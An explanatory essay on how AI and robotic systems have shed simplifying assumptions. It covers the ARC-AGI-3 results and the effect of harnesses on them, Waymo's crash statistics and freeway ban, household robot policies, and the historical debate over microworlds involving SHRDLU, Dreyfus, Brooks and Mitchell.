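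A better way to separate the two difficulties is to give models the same problem in different forms. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this with mathematical problems such as deciding how much stock a shop should order. The written form gives the model all the figures, while in the interactive form the model runs the shop week by week and has to discover the demand for each product as earlier orders fill the storeroom. Models did well on the written problems and much worse on the interactive ones.

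Shen and colleagues then trained a fairly small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on three families of interactive problems. They scored it on a scale where 0 matches a simple default strategy and 1 matches the best strategy available to someone who knows everything about the problem. The model's average score across five families rose from 0.204 to 0.815, and it also improved on eight families it had not trained on. Most of the improvement came from learning to act step by step, since the underlying mathematics had not been the main obstacle.

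This makes the two ways of learning rules harder to distinguish. The model discovered each shop's demand within a single session, but it had learned how to do so by practicing extensively on similar problems, with automatic scoring and as many restarts as it needed. Before crediting a model with this ability, a forecaster should check how closely its training resembled the test.

### ARC-AGI-3

The most thorough test of working out rules in one sitting is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, launched in March 2026. It has 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). In one game, black pieces move together with their reflections across a line, and the player has to work out that the pieces must cover all the yellow targets.

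The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural conventions, such as green meaning "go". Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, movement and goals. The designers also checked that random play would solve a level less than once in 10,000 attempts. Later levels add new rules to the earlier ones, so a player has to remember what worked.

Only 25 of the games are public. The Foundation keeps the other 110 private and made them different and harder, because developers could otherwise train a model on thousands of imitations of the public games.

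The score depends on the number of actions. If a typical successful player finishes a level in 10 actions and the AI takes 20, the AI gets (10/20)² = 25% for that level. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. Thinking does not count as an action. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models* (2026) explains that each restart does, and that it returns the player only to the start of the current level. The scoring therefore penalises the kind of practice that MuZero and Go-Explore depended on.

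The human benchmark comes from nearly 500 members of the public, who played at a testing centre in San Francisco. The Foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each game, usually out of about ten who tried it. In the public games listed in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, reached the end.

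The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. An online critic objected in *momom2's Shortform* that this guarantees high human scores and penalizes anything below them. The objection was fair when the Foundation was contrasting 100% for people with less than 1% for AI. But the baseline also means that a program scoring 100% has done better than the average tester, who often failed to finish.

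### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

No leading model scored above 0.5% on the private games at launch. GPT-5.5 still scored 0.43% in May, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose very quickly, as the table shows. One column gives results from a minimal harness, which keeps only the notes a model chooses to write. The other gives results from the Provider Adapter, a harness that also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the earlier parts of a long game.

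| Date in 2026 | Model | Minimal harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 100% |

The November figure comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, and Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it required the adapter. ARC Prize also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% on 10 November and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on 9 November. These may also be adapter scores, since the score listed for GPT-6 is one.

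With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Leading models that work out a game's rules now generally play it about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. But Astra's best run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers received about $13 per game before bonuses.

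Astra kept track of the rules in its notes, using a shorthand it invented for each game to record where things were, what each control did and which actions should come next. MuZero needed millions of games to store similar knowledge in a neural network.

Smaller models remain far behind. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which the model infers a rule from a few worked examples, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. It is evidently worse at discovering a rule by acting than at recognising one in examples chosen for it, although the harness may account for part of the gap.

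### Did the harness do the work?

Much of the rise in scores came from better harnesses. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, the official harness discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI roughly tripled the model's score by keeping the reasoning and summarising older material. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, although the models used different harnesses. With the minimal harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

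In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much different kinds of help raised a model's score. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games, where its official score was 13.3%. Showing it pictures instead of grids of numbers raised the score to 47.3%. More time and a continuous conversation brought the score to 65.8%, and written notes brought it to 70.1%. The model reached 94.1% when it could look back at any earlier screen, and 99% when it could also read the exact colours of individual squares. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% with the same harness.

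ARC Prize warns that the public games are easier and that developers can tailor a harness to them. An early harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. VISTA looks less narrowly tailored, because the same design also helped GPT-5.6 Sol beat novice players on a set of 34 browser games.

None of these aids gives the model the rules. The Provider Adapter lets a model keep its earlier reasoning, as every human tester could, and an AI system would normally have the same memory in a real job. The adapter scores are therefore the better measure of whether AI systems can discover rules, under the earlier principle that any aid available in the real task is allowed. VISTA provides a perfect record of past screens, which a person wouldn't have, but office software could provide one too. The minimal harness is still useful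 for comparing models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a truly general system should succeed with it.

The assumption of known rules has therefore been removed twice. In 2019, MuZero played at a superhuman level without being given the rules, but it had unlimited practice. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra played at or above the level of a typical successful player without being given the rules, seeing each game only once. A forecaster who counted the assumption as removed in 2019 would have expected too much of AI systems for most of the time since.

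The second removal also has limits. ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, change only when the player acts and have a fixed goal, and the median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. A new employee also has to work out unwritten rules, but this takes months, during which colleagues react and some mistakes are permanent.

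## Which assumptions have robots and driverless cars shed, and which remain?

Companies that build driverless cars have to write down many of the assumptions their software depends on. They do this in the car's operational design domain, which may limit it to certain districts, road types, speeds, hours and kinds of weather. The scale engineers use to grade automation also takes such limits into account. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, explains that a Level 4 car does all the driving without supervision under certain conditions. A Level 5 car would do so under all conditions, and nobody has built one.

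Household robots rarely come with such a document, so a forecaster has to use the details of each demonstration to work out what the robots depend on.

### From empty autobahns to city streets

In the 1980s Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, fitted a van with cameras and computers. By 1987 it could drive itself at up to 96 km/h on an empty stretch of autobahn. An autobahn is a good place to start because it has no junctions, pedestrians or oncoming cars, and its lane markings are clear. In 1995 his team's Mercedes drove from Munich to Denmark and back through ordinary traffic, reaching 175 km/h. It drove itself about 95% of the way, but the human driver had to take over every nine kilometres on average.

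DARPA, the US military's research agency, removed the human driver in its 2004 Grand Challenge. It offered a million dollars for the fastest vehicle to finish a course of about 142 miles across the Mojave Desert. The best one covered just over seven miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours. Each team received a file of GPS points marking the route, and the organisers paused vehicles to keep them apart, so a vehicle rarely had to react to another.

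The 2007 Urban Challenge added traffic. Eleven vehicles shared the streets of a disused air force base in California with each other and dozens of cars driven by people. They had six hours to cover about 60 miles, obeying California traffic law as they merged, parked and took turns at four-way stops. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon University's Boss won with an average speed of about 14 miles an hour. DARPA gave the teams a map of the roads and kept pedestrians and traffic lights off the course.

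Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project. According to IIHS, it opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024.

| Milestone | Other road users | Help with the route | Person who could step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich to Denmark, 1995 | Freeway traffic | The driver chose the roads | In the driving seat |
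| Grand Challenge, 2005 | Kept apart | GPS points along the course | Nobody, apart from a remote stop |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | Cars only | A map of the road network | Nobody, apart from a remote stop |
| Waymo's city service, 2026 | Everyone on a city street | Detailed maps made in advance | Remote staff who can advise the car |

The first two rows show that researchers sometimes, in effect, bring back one assumption in order to drop a harder one. Dickmanns's car coped with traffic but had a human driver in reserve, while DARPA's desert vehicles had no driver but faced no traffic. The ranking rule for sets of assumptions doesn't determine which achievement was greater. The Urban Challenge was the first of these events in which vehicles handled traffic without a human driver in reserve.

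Freeways also came first for Dickmanns but late for Waymo, which did not offer the public freeway rides until November 2025, five years after it opened in Phoenix. When a person at the wheel can deal with rare cases, the system only has to handle ordinary driving, which is easiest on a freeway. A driverless system also has to handle the rare cases, such as a mattress in the fast lane at 65 miles an hour. The order in which tasks are solved therefore depends on how reliable the system has to be, which is one more reason to state a level of performance before calling an assumption removed.

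### The evidence from 271 million miles

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for people driving in the same places. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the whole distance. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had. The figures count every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever caused it.

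The size of the fleet matters because serious crashes are rare. In February 2023, Waymo (2023) reported on its first million driverless miles, which included two collisions of the kind people report to the police. That was too few miles to show much about serious injuries. Human drivers in these cities have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have an 81% chance of driving a million miles without one. A fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it was safer than human drivers. The RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety* (2016) put the distance for deaths at 275 million miles without a fatal crash.

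The breakdown by crash type bears on the assumption about other agents. At junctions, where a driver has to predict what others will do, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, compared with an expected 404. The improvement was smallest for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with an expected 169. Even a careful car has limited ability to prevent another driver from hitting it from behind. Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of the injury crashes that remain.

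Independent researchers have found a smaller but still large advantage. IIHS studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In San Francisco they had only 35% fewer crashes overall, and in Austin they had 4% more, although the Austin sample was small. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The gap probably comes partly from counting different crashes and partly from Waymo weighting the human figures towards the districts where its cars drive most.

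The comparison is limited by where the service operates. Waymo notes that the cities have no appreciable snowfall, so the data cannot show how the cars would cope with snow. The company also cannot adjust for the time of day, because the figures on how far people drive are annual averages. The human figures also leave out freeways, which is the most important limit for what happened next.

### The return of the freeway restriction

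Waymo's trouble with closed roads began in Phoenix in April 2026. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes a recall notice that describes six events, five of them on one day, in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. The Washington Times (2026) reported that on 18 May seven cars drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco area. Waymo restricted its freeway driving and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, records that every driverless vehicle had the new version by 29 June. Waymo had also arranged for remote staff to give more help if a car entered a construction zone.

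Freeway rides resumed later in the year. Then, on 5 November, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another car met a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which police cars hold back traffic in all lanes while officers clear debris. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars, hesitated, and fell back into line after officers closed the gap.

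California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, finding "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department saw a pattern that earlier fixes had not corrected, while Waymo described largely isolated incidents without injuries or collisions. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that these rides had been available in five of its 13 operating areas. Rides on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel.

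It is hard to tell how often the cars fail without knowing how many closures they handled correctly. The incidents are also less independent than they look, because seven cars with the same software may well make the same mistake at the same cones, which seven human drivers would be unlikely to do. A fault that is rare across all roads can be almost certain to occur at one particular place.

The evidence about rare situations changed, but nothing suggests that the cars had become worse at driving since the summer. Under the test for removal set out earlier, a system has to succeed across a class of tasks, and the class of freeway journeys includes those that encounter a road closure. A forecaster who recorded "no freeways" as a removed assumption in November 2025 therefore did so too early, and the pause is better treated as a correction to the record than as a loss of capability.

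The restored restriction also covers much more than the situations the cars handled badly. The cars could follow lanes, merge and keep their distance. They had difficulty when temporary arrangements overrode the usual ones, as when cones contradict the lane markings or a line of patrol cars means that nobody may pass. In the terms of the longer list, the rules had changed and other agents were signalling the change. Because the cars did not reliably recognise construction zones, Waymo could be sure of keeping them out only by barring the whole road type.

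Speed makes this worse. A car that gets confused on a residential street can stop and ask a remote worker for advice, which more or less restores the assumption that the world won't change while the car decides. On a freeway, stopping is itself dangerous. The recall notice suggests such a conflict, since it attributes the events partly to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The problem extends beyond freeways. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) describes a July letter in which the head of NHTSA told the industry that driverless cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

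A domain can also shrink for reasons that have little to do with skill. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The regulator objected both to the crash and to what Cruise had told it about the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the service a year later. Cruise's disappearance from the streets was therefore a poor measure of how well AI could drive. Forecasters should record when a company or regulator permits something separately from when the evidence shows that a system can do it.

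### Hands, drones and table tennis

Robots that have to touch objects have developed more slowly than driverless cars, which mostly have to avoid touching them. Each of the best-known successes with these robots kept some condition fixed.

In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, held in California in June 2015, robots had to act as rescuers after a simulated industrial accident. They had an hour to drive a small vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks, and the winner, from the South Korean institute KAIST, took about 44 minutes. Many of the other robots fell over, some while opening the door. The contest tested balance and strength in a damaged building, but it still relied largely on human judgment. Operators out of sight of the course looked at the robot's sensor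 readings and told it what to do next, although DARPA limited the connection so that they could not steer every movement.

OpenAI's robot hand, introduced in October 2019, manipulated a Rubik's Cube without human help. A standard algorithm worked out which faces to turn, so the hard part was turning them with five fingers without dropping the cube. The hand learned entirely in simulation, by a method that OpenAI called automatic domain randomisation:

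1. The program begins in one simulated world with fixed values for friction, the size of the cube and so on.
2. When it performs well enough, the range of one of these values widens a little.
3. The program practises in worlds drawn at random from the wider ranges, and the cycle repeats.

By the end of training, the program had practised in so many different simulated worlds that the real one was another variation. It also had a memory, which let it adjust to the physics of the cube it was holding. This is a limited way of coping with unknown rules, but it let the hand keep working in a rubber glove. Training took about 13,000 years of simulated experience, and the hand still completed only 20% of the hardest scrambles and 60% of easier ones. In the best runs, sensors inside the cube measured how its faces were turned.

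Drones have done much better. Swift, built at the University of Zurich, raced three champion pilots in 2022 and won 15 of 25 races, as its makers reported in *Nature* in 2023. Its camera, motion sensors and computer were all on board. The track had seven gates in fixed positions, and Swift had learned to fly it in a simulator that its makers had corrected with recordings of real flights. The pilots had a week to practise. Swift treated each race as a time trial, flying as fast as it could whether it was ahead or behind.

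In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a competition in Abu Dhabi and then beat three former champions of a professional league in knockout races. It had a single forward-facing camera and reached about 96 km/h. It had less help from sensors than earlier racing drones, but the team could still prepare for the course.

Table tennis adds an opponent whose shots the robot must respond to. In 2024, Google DeepMind's robot arm played 29 people it had not played before and won 13 of the matches. It beat all the beginners and 55% of the intermediate players, but lost to everyone more advanced. It still relied on cameras fixed around the table to track the ball and a motion-capture system to track the opponent's bat, and the human always served. The robot learned in simulation, but each round of matches with people supplied real examples of incoming balls for the next round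 of simulated practice.

Across these projects, results were best where the robot had the least contact with objects. A drone touches only air, a bat touches the ball for about a thousandth of a second, and a hand turning a cube touches it constantly. The comparison is rough because the projects differ in date, budget and standard of success, but it suggests that contact is the main difficulty in housework.

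### Chores in unfamiliar homes

The newest household robots run on general policies, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements for many different tasks. Most of these networks start from a model already trained on pictures and text from the internet, so they do not have to learn from scratch what a plate is.

Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, tested π0.5, a robot control policy that appeared in April 2025, in homes that were not in its training data. That data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in roughly 100 homes, along with a much larger quantity of other data. In three unfamiliar homes, a two-armed, wheeled robot put dishes in the sink, put things away in drawers, picked up laundry and made beds. Some of these jobs took 10 to 15 minutes. Performance in new homes improved as the number of training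 homes grew, and with about 100 it came close to that of a policy trained in the test home itself.

The company scored these tests by how many stages of a chore the robot completed, so the robot could score well without finishing the chore. The failures the company listed fit the four main assumptions surprisingly well. The robot's arm could block its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, which is an example of partial observability. On longer jobs, it could lose track of what it was doing and open and close the same drawer several times. Other failures fit less well, such as cabinets that were physically hard for the robot to open.

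Later versions became more dependable at particular jobs. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that π*0.6 had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. The policy had practised on real robots while people corrected its mistakes and marked whether each attempt succeeded. A second network learned to predict how close the robot was to finishing, so that training could favour movements that brought it closer. This roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. Training still relied on people for scoring and resets.

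The company then tried everyday challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed as an "Olympics" for humanoid robots, including turning a sock the right way out, using a key and washing a greasy pan. After a few hours of demonstrations for each task, its robots succeeded 52% of the time. They could not attempt one challenge, involving an inside-out shirt, because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

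Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, from March 2025, shows how much practice can help in a fixed setting. After 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations of each task, a two-armed tabletop robot averaged 79% on a set of long, delicate tasks that included folding an origami fox. It succeeded every time at packing a lunch box, which took over two minutes. A successor released that September could look up local recycling rules on the web before sorting rubbish. A person in a new city might do the same, so under the earlier rule on permitted aids this counts as dealing with unknown rules.

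Longer chores were much harder. In a 2025 contest called the BEHAVIOR Challenge, programs had to complete 50 household tasks in simulated homes, with 10,000 human demonstrations to learn from. The winner earned 26% of the available points. All of these results are at least about a year old, and newer programs probably do better.

Some companies use people to do what their robots cannot. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, it said that a remote operator could take over for chores the robot did not know. That may be a sensible way to sell a robot and collect data, but it makes a finished chore weak evidence of what the software can do on its own.

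Robotics research also has a much lower standard for reliability than driving does. Waymo's cars have one injury crash in about 1.5 million miles. A robot that puts away 95% of the dishes without breaking them would count as a research success.

### Why physical skills came later

Contact is hard to simulate because tiny differences have large effects. A fingertip a tenth of a millimetre above a mug exerts no force on it, but lowering it by another tenth may push the mug over. Whether a grip holds or slips depends on moisture and wear that the simulator doesn't model. Cloth, food and cables also change shape. The flight of a drone or a ball is easier to simulate because it follows smooth equations with a few unknown numbers in them. OpenAI trained a robot hand in thousands of slightly wrong simulations, but this method requires an enormous amount of practice, and the hand still usually failed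 at the hardest Rubik's Cube scrambles.

Practising in the real world avoids the need for a simulator, but it is very slow. A robot that needed one minute for each attempt would take more than nine years to match the number of games that AlphaGo Zero played in three days. Using more robots helps. In 2016 Google reported that up to 14 robot arms had made about 800,000 attempts to grasp objects over two months. Those arms picked objects out of a bin and dropped them back in, so the task reset itself. Few chores reset themselves, and a robot practising washing dishes, for example, would need someone to dirty them again after each successful attempt.

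Errors also accumulate when nobody can undo them. Suppose that tidying a kitchen takes 50 steps and any failure ruins the job. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8% of kitchens, and one that gets 99% right will finish 61%. If the second robot can notice and repair half of its mistakes, the figure rises to about 78%. But some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be repaired, whereas a chess program can take back any move during practice.

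The remaining shortage for robots is data. Language models learn from text that people had already written for other reasons, but few people have recorded the forces their fingers apply while washing dishes. Physical Intelligence trained its first general policy, in 2024, on about 10,000 hours of robot data, which was a lot for the field. If Waymo's cars average 20 miles an hour, they have driven for more than 13 million hours without anyone at the wheel. This difference helps to explain why machines learned to drive through San Francisco before they learned to tidy an empty kitchen, even though the streets are full of other agents. Driverless cars collect data on the same trips that earn money, and human drivers could collect it before the cars were able to drive themselves.

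### Moravec's paradox and a further assumption

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, noticed the general pattern long before most of these machines existed. In *Mind Children* (1988) he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year ...". This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that sight and movement have evolved in animals over hundreds of millions of years, so people see and move well without noticing how. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are not especially good at it, so it looks harder than it is.

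The paradox rests on striking examples rather than a random sample of tasks, and it has counterexamples. Autopilots were landing airliners in the 1960s, three decades before a computer beat the world chess champion. This exception makes sense because the engineers could still assume that the runway would supply radio beams, that the aerodynamics were well understood and that the aircraft would touch nothing until the last moment.

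The four main assumptions do not fully capture Moravec's observation. Suppose a robot has to turn a sock the right way out. Cameras surround the table, engineers have given the robot everything they know about cloth, the job takes under a minute, and nobody else is in the room. All four assumptions hold as closely as anyone could arrange, but the task is still harder for a machine than chess, even though chess has an opponent and a longer horizon.

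The longer list does better, because it includes an accurate simulator, resets at will and unlimited practice, and a robot handling a real sock has none of these. But it still omits the assumption that someone else will do the seeing and moving, which held for game programs. When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, Aja Huang, a member of the DeepMind team, sat at the board and placed its stones. The program received the position as a grid of symbols and replied with a point on the grid.

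One could call this the assumption of a ready-made interface, meaning that the situation reaches the agent already divided into the relevant objects and its actions are carried out exactly as chosen. Like the rest of the combined list, it is a reconstruction. It differs from full observability, which concerns whether the information is available at all. A sharp photograph of a kitchen drawer may show every fork, but a program still has to find the forks among several million pixels. It also differs from the assumption that the outcomes of actions are certain, since a backgammon program deals with random dice rolls but doesn't have to handle the dice physically.

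This assumption covers both perception and physical action, and AI systems have progressed much further on perception. Neural networks now identify objects in photographs well enough for a taxi service, and the policy controlling a household robot can get this ability from a model trained on internet data. Robot hands are further behind, partly because there is too little data and partly because of hardware. No amount of training would have got that gripper into the sleeve. A forecaster should therefore record perception and physical action separately, and note when the robot's body is the limit.

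π0.5 improved steadily in unfamiliar homes as its makers added homes to its training data, which suggests that missing data accounts for a good part of the delay in robots' physical skill. This is some evidence against Moravec's explanation. If physical skill were hard mainly because evolution needed so long to produce it, a few hundred hours of examples should not get a robot very far. More data may not be enough, however. Waymo has far more experience than any household robot, and its cars still drove into closed lanes.

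## Does success in a simplified world count as progress toward general AI?

The road closures that confused Waymo's cars illustrate the old worry that a system can do very well in a restricted setting without being any closer to coping with an unrestricted one. If this is usually the case, a forecaster who tracks removed assumptions is tracking progress that will stop short of general AI. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued about this since the 1960s, often citing a program that moved toy blocks.

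### SHRDLU and the microworlds

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970. The user typed instructions in English, and the program moved blocks and pyramids around a simulated table. If the user told it to grasp "the pyramid" and there were several, it replied that it didn't know which one the user meant. When told to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box, SHRDLU correctly interpreted "it" as the taller block. The user could also define a new word, such as "steeple" for a certain kind of stack, and SHRDLU could then build one.

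About fifty words were enough to describe everything on SHRDLU's table. The program had a complete and accurate record of every object, its moves had predictable results, and nothing changed unless it acted. Winograd said in a 1991 interview that he had worked through the program's sample conversation line by line, and that nobody had tried to make a version that strangers could use.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at MIT, called this kind of simplified setting a micro-world. Their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (1970) describes it as a fairyland where almost every statement would be false of the real world. They wrote that AI was already good at puzzles and games by human standards, but hardly approached a small child's understanding of space, time or what people want. In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*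 (1971), they explained that they preferred blocks and children's stories to the traditional puzzles and games as research subjects.

In one of the stories, Janet tells Bill that his ball isn't very good and offers him a lollipop for it. To understand the story, a program has to recognise that she is bargaining. It will misunderstand if it believes the ball is bad because she says so, or concludes that she dislikes it. Minsky and Papert hoped to write a small theory of bargaining, another of flattery and so on, until a machine had enough of them to cope with ordinary life. They guessed that this would take the equivalent of less than a million statements.

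### Why Dreyfus thought the pieces would not join up

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT in the 1960s, thought this plan could not work. He and his brother Stuart, an engineer, gave their reasons in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). They accept that physicists often start with a simple, isolated system and gradually make it more realistic, which works because the parts of a physical system obey the same laws when joined. But they argue that business and the theatre each make sense only to someone who already shares a general understanding of what people do and why, so they are not separate parts that add up to everyday life.

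Notes from a lecture by Dreyfus (1998) give the example of a programmer who writes a rule that someone who already has a thing won't want another as a present. The rule is wrong about dollar bills, marbles and cookies, so the programmer adds exceptions. But a child may have too many marbles, so the exceptions need exceptions, and there is no obvious place to stop.

This objection identifies an assumption missing from the longer list, that the designers have settled in advance what could matter to the task. This could be called the closed-domain assumption. SHRDLU, for example, never had to consider whether a block was hot or belonged to someone else. Including this assumption in the list concedes a good deal to Dreyfus, because designers can't remove it by adding one consideration at a time.

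Dreyfus also accused AI researchers of a "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that any improvement in a program, however trivial, is a step along a continuous path to general intelligence. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to a monkey that climbs a tree and claims to be making progress towards the moon.

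An early success is stronger evidence of progress toward general AI when fewer dead-end approaches could have produced it. Suppose a new approach has a 1% chance of leading to general AI, and any approach that did so would certainly play good chess. If only 5% of dead ends could also play good chess, seeing the approach do so raises the chance to about 17%. If 90% could, the chance rises only to 1.1%. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay, gives a reason why people misjudge how many dead ends could succeed. It says people once assumed that a chess-playing computer would have to think, since the only known chess players could think. They learned otherwise only when somebody built a good chess program.

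The first-step argument shows that early success is weak evidence of progress toward general AI, but it doesn't show whether AI researchers' methods can take them further.

### Brooks and Mitchell

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, raised a more practical objection in two 1991 papers, *Intelligence without Representation* and *Intelligence without Reason*. He argued that researchers who simplify the world do the hardest part of the work themselves. Suppose a program has to get some bananas that are out of reach, and its programmer tells it that a person can stand on a chair. Finding the solution is then easy, because the programmer has already picked the chair out of a cluttered room and ignored its colour, its shadow and the coat hanging on it. Game programs relied on the same kind of ready-made interface.

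Brooks proposed to build complete but very simple robots that worked in ordinary rooms from the start. The first layer of control kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and later layers gave it destinations. One robot from his laboratory, Herbert, roamed the offices collecting empty drink cans. Brooks also advanced in small steps, but he simplified the robot's job rather than its surroundings.

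Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient for this purpose. He argued that an operating system or a database is also a real environment, since people built it for their own use, and that experiments there are cheaper and need less specialised skill. Later developments fit Etzioni's view better. Brooks's approach led to useful machines, and the company he co-founded sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners, but adding layers did not produce anything like human reasoning. The broadest AI systems now work mainly with text and software.

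Mitchell restated the objection for deep learning after it had produced a new run of successes and optimistic forecasts. She points out that researchers name benchmarks after broad abilities, such as reading comprehension, but test only narrow versions of them. Neural networks can also succeed by learning shortcuts. For example, a network might recognise cows by the grass behind them, and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. In such cases the system succeeds because of the simplification, so researchers can't build on that success once the simplification is removed.

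### The rigid beam

Engineers also begin with false assumptions. In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes an engineer who assumes that a steel beam is perfectly rigid in order to calculate the forces in a structure. Real beams bend, so the engineer then checks whether these forces would bend the real beam by more than a tiny amount. Engineers keep removing unrealistic assumptions this way until the remaining ones are "true enough". Russell was discussing mathematical proofs about the safety of AI systems, so using his example to defend simplified worlds in AI research extends his argument.

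Minsky and Papert had defended micro-worlds with a similar story. Their engineer assumes that a machine has no friction and calculates that it will offer infinite resistance to any disturbance at one frequency. The result is absurd, but it correctly shows that something interesting happens near that frequency. A second model with friction replaces the infinity with two ordinary resonances close together.

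The beam is a favourable example because engineers can calculate how wrong they are. A load F in the middle of a beam of length L, supported at both ends, bends it by

FL³ / 48EI,

where E is the stiffness of the steel and I depends on the shape of the beam's cross-section. A one-tonne load on a typical four-metre beam bends it by about three millimetres, which is less than a thousandth of its length. AI researchers have no such formula. When they moved from chess to poker, ordinary game search did not become slightly less accurate. It stopped working.

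The comparison with engineering therefore works only if methods still work, perhaps with some additions, after researchers remove an assumption. The finished program may have to change. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) notes that people typically have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow AI system after even a small change of context. This does not undermine the comparison if they can use the same method in the new version.

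Another reason to work in steps is that later obstacles may be invisible until researchers have overcome the earlier ones. *The AI Progress Paradox* gives driverless cars as an example. A car has to stay in its lane before its makers can learn about windblown rubbish, and it has to cope with rubbish before it can drive far enough to meet many fire crews. A Cruise car drove into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete. This pattern is a good argument for simplified worlds as a research strategy, but it makes forecasting harder, because any list of remaining assumptions is probably too short.

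### What carried over from games

The best-known video game programs did not become general systems. AlphaStar played only StarCraft II and OpenAI Five played only Dota 2, but their methods have been used much more widely.

OpenAI Five learned by PPO, a policy-gradient method that adjusts a network to make actions more likely if they led to high rewards. OpenAI used the same algorithm for its robot hand and, in 2022, to train language models to follow instructions, with a second network scoring each answer by how much people would probably like it. DeepMind adapted MuZero to compress YouTube videos, which reduced the amount of data by about 4%. Russell lists bidding for advertisements and grasping unfamiliar objects among the uses of reinforcement learning, and adds that algorithms closely related to game search plan routes and help to design proteins.

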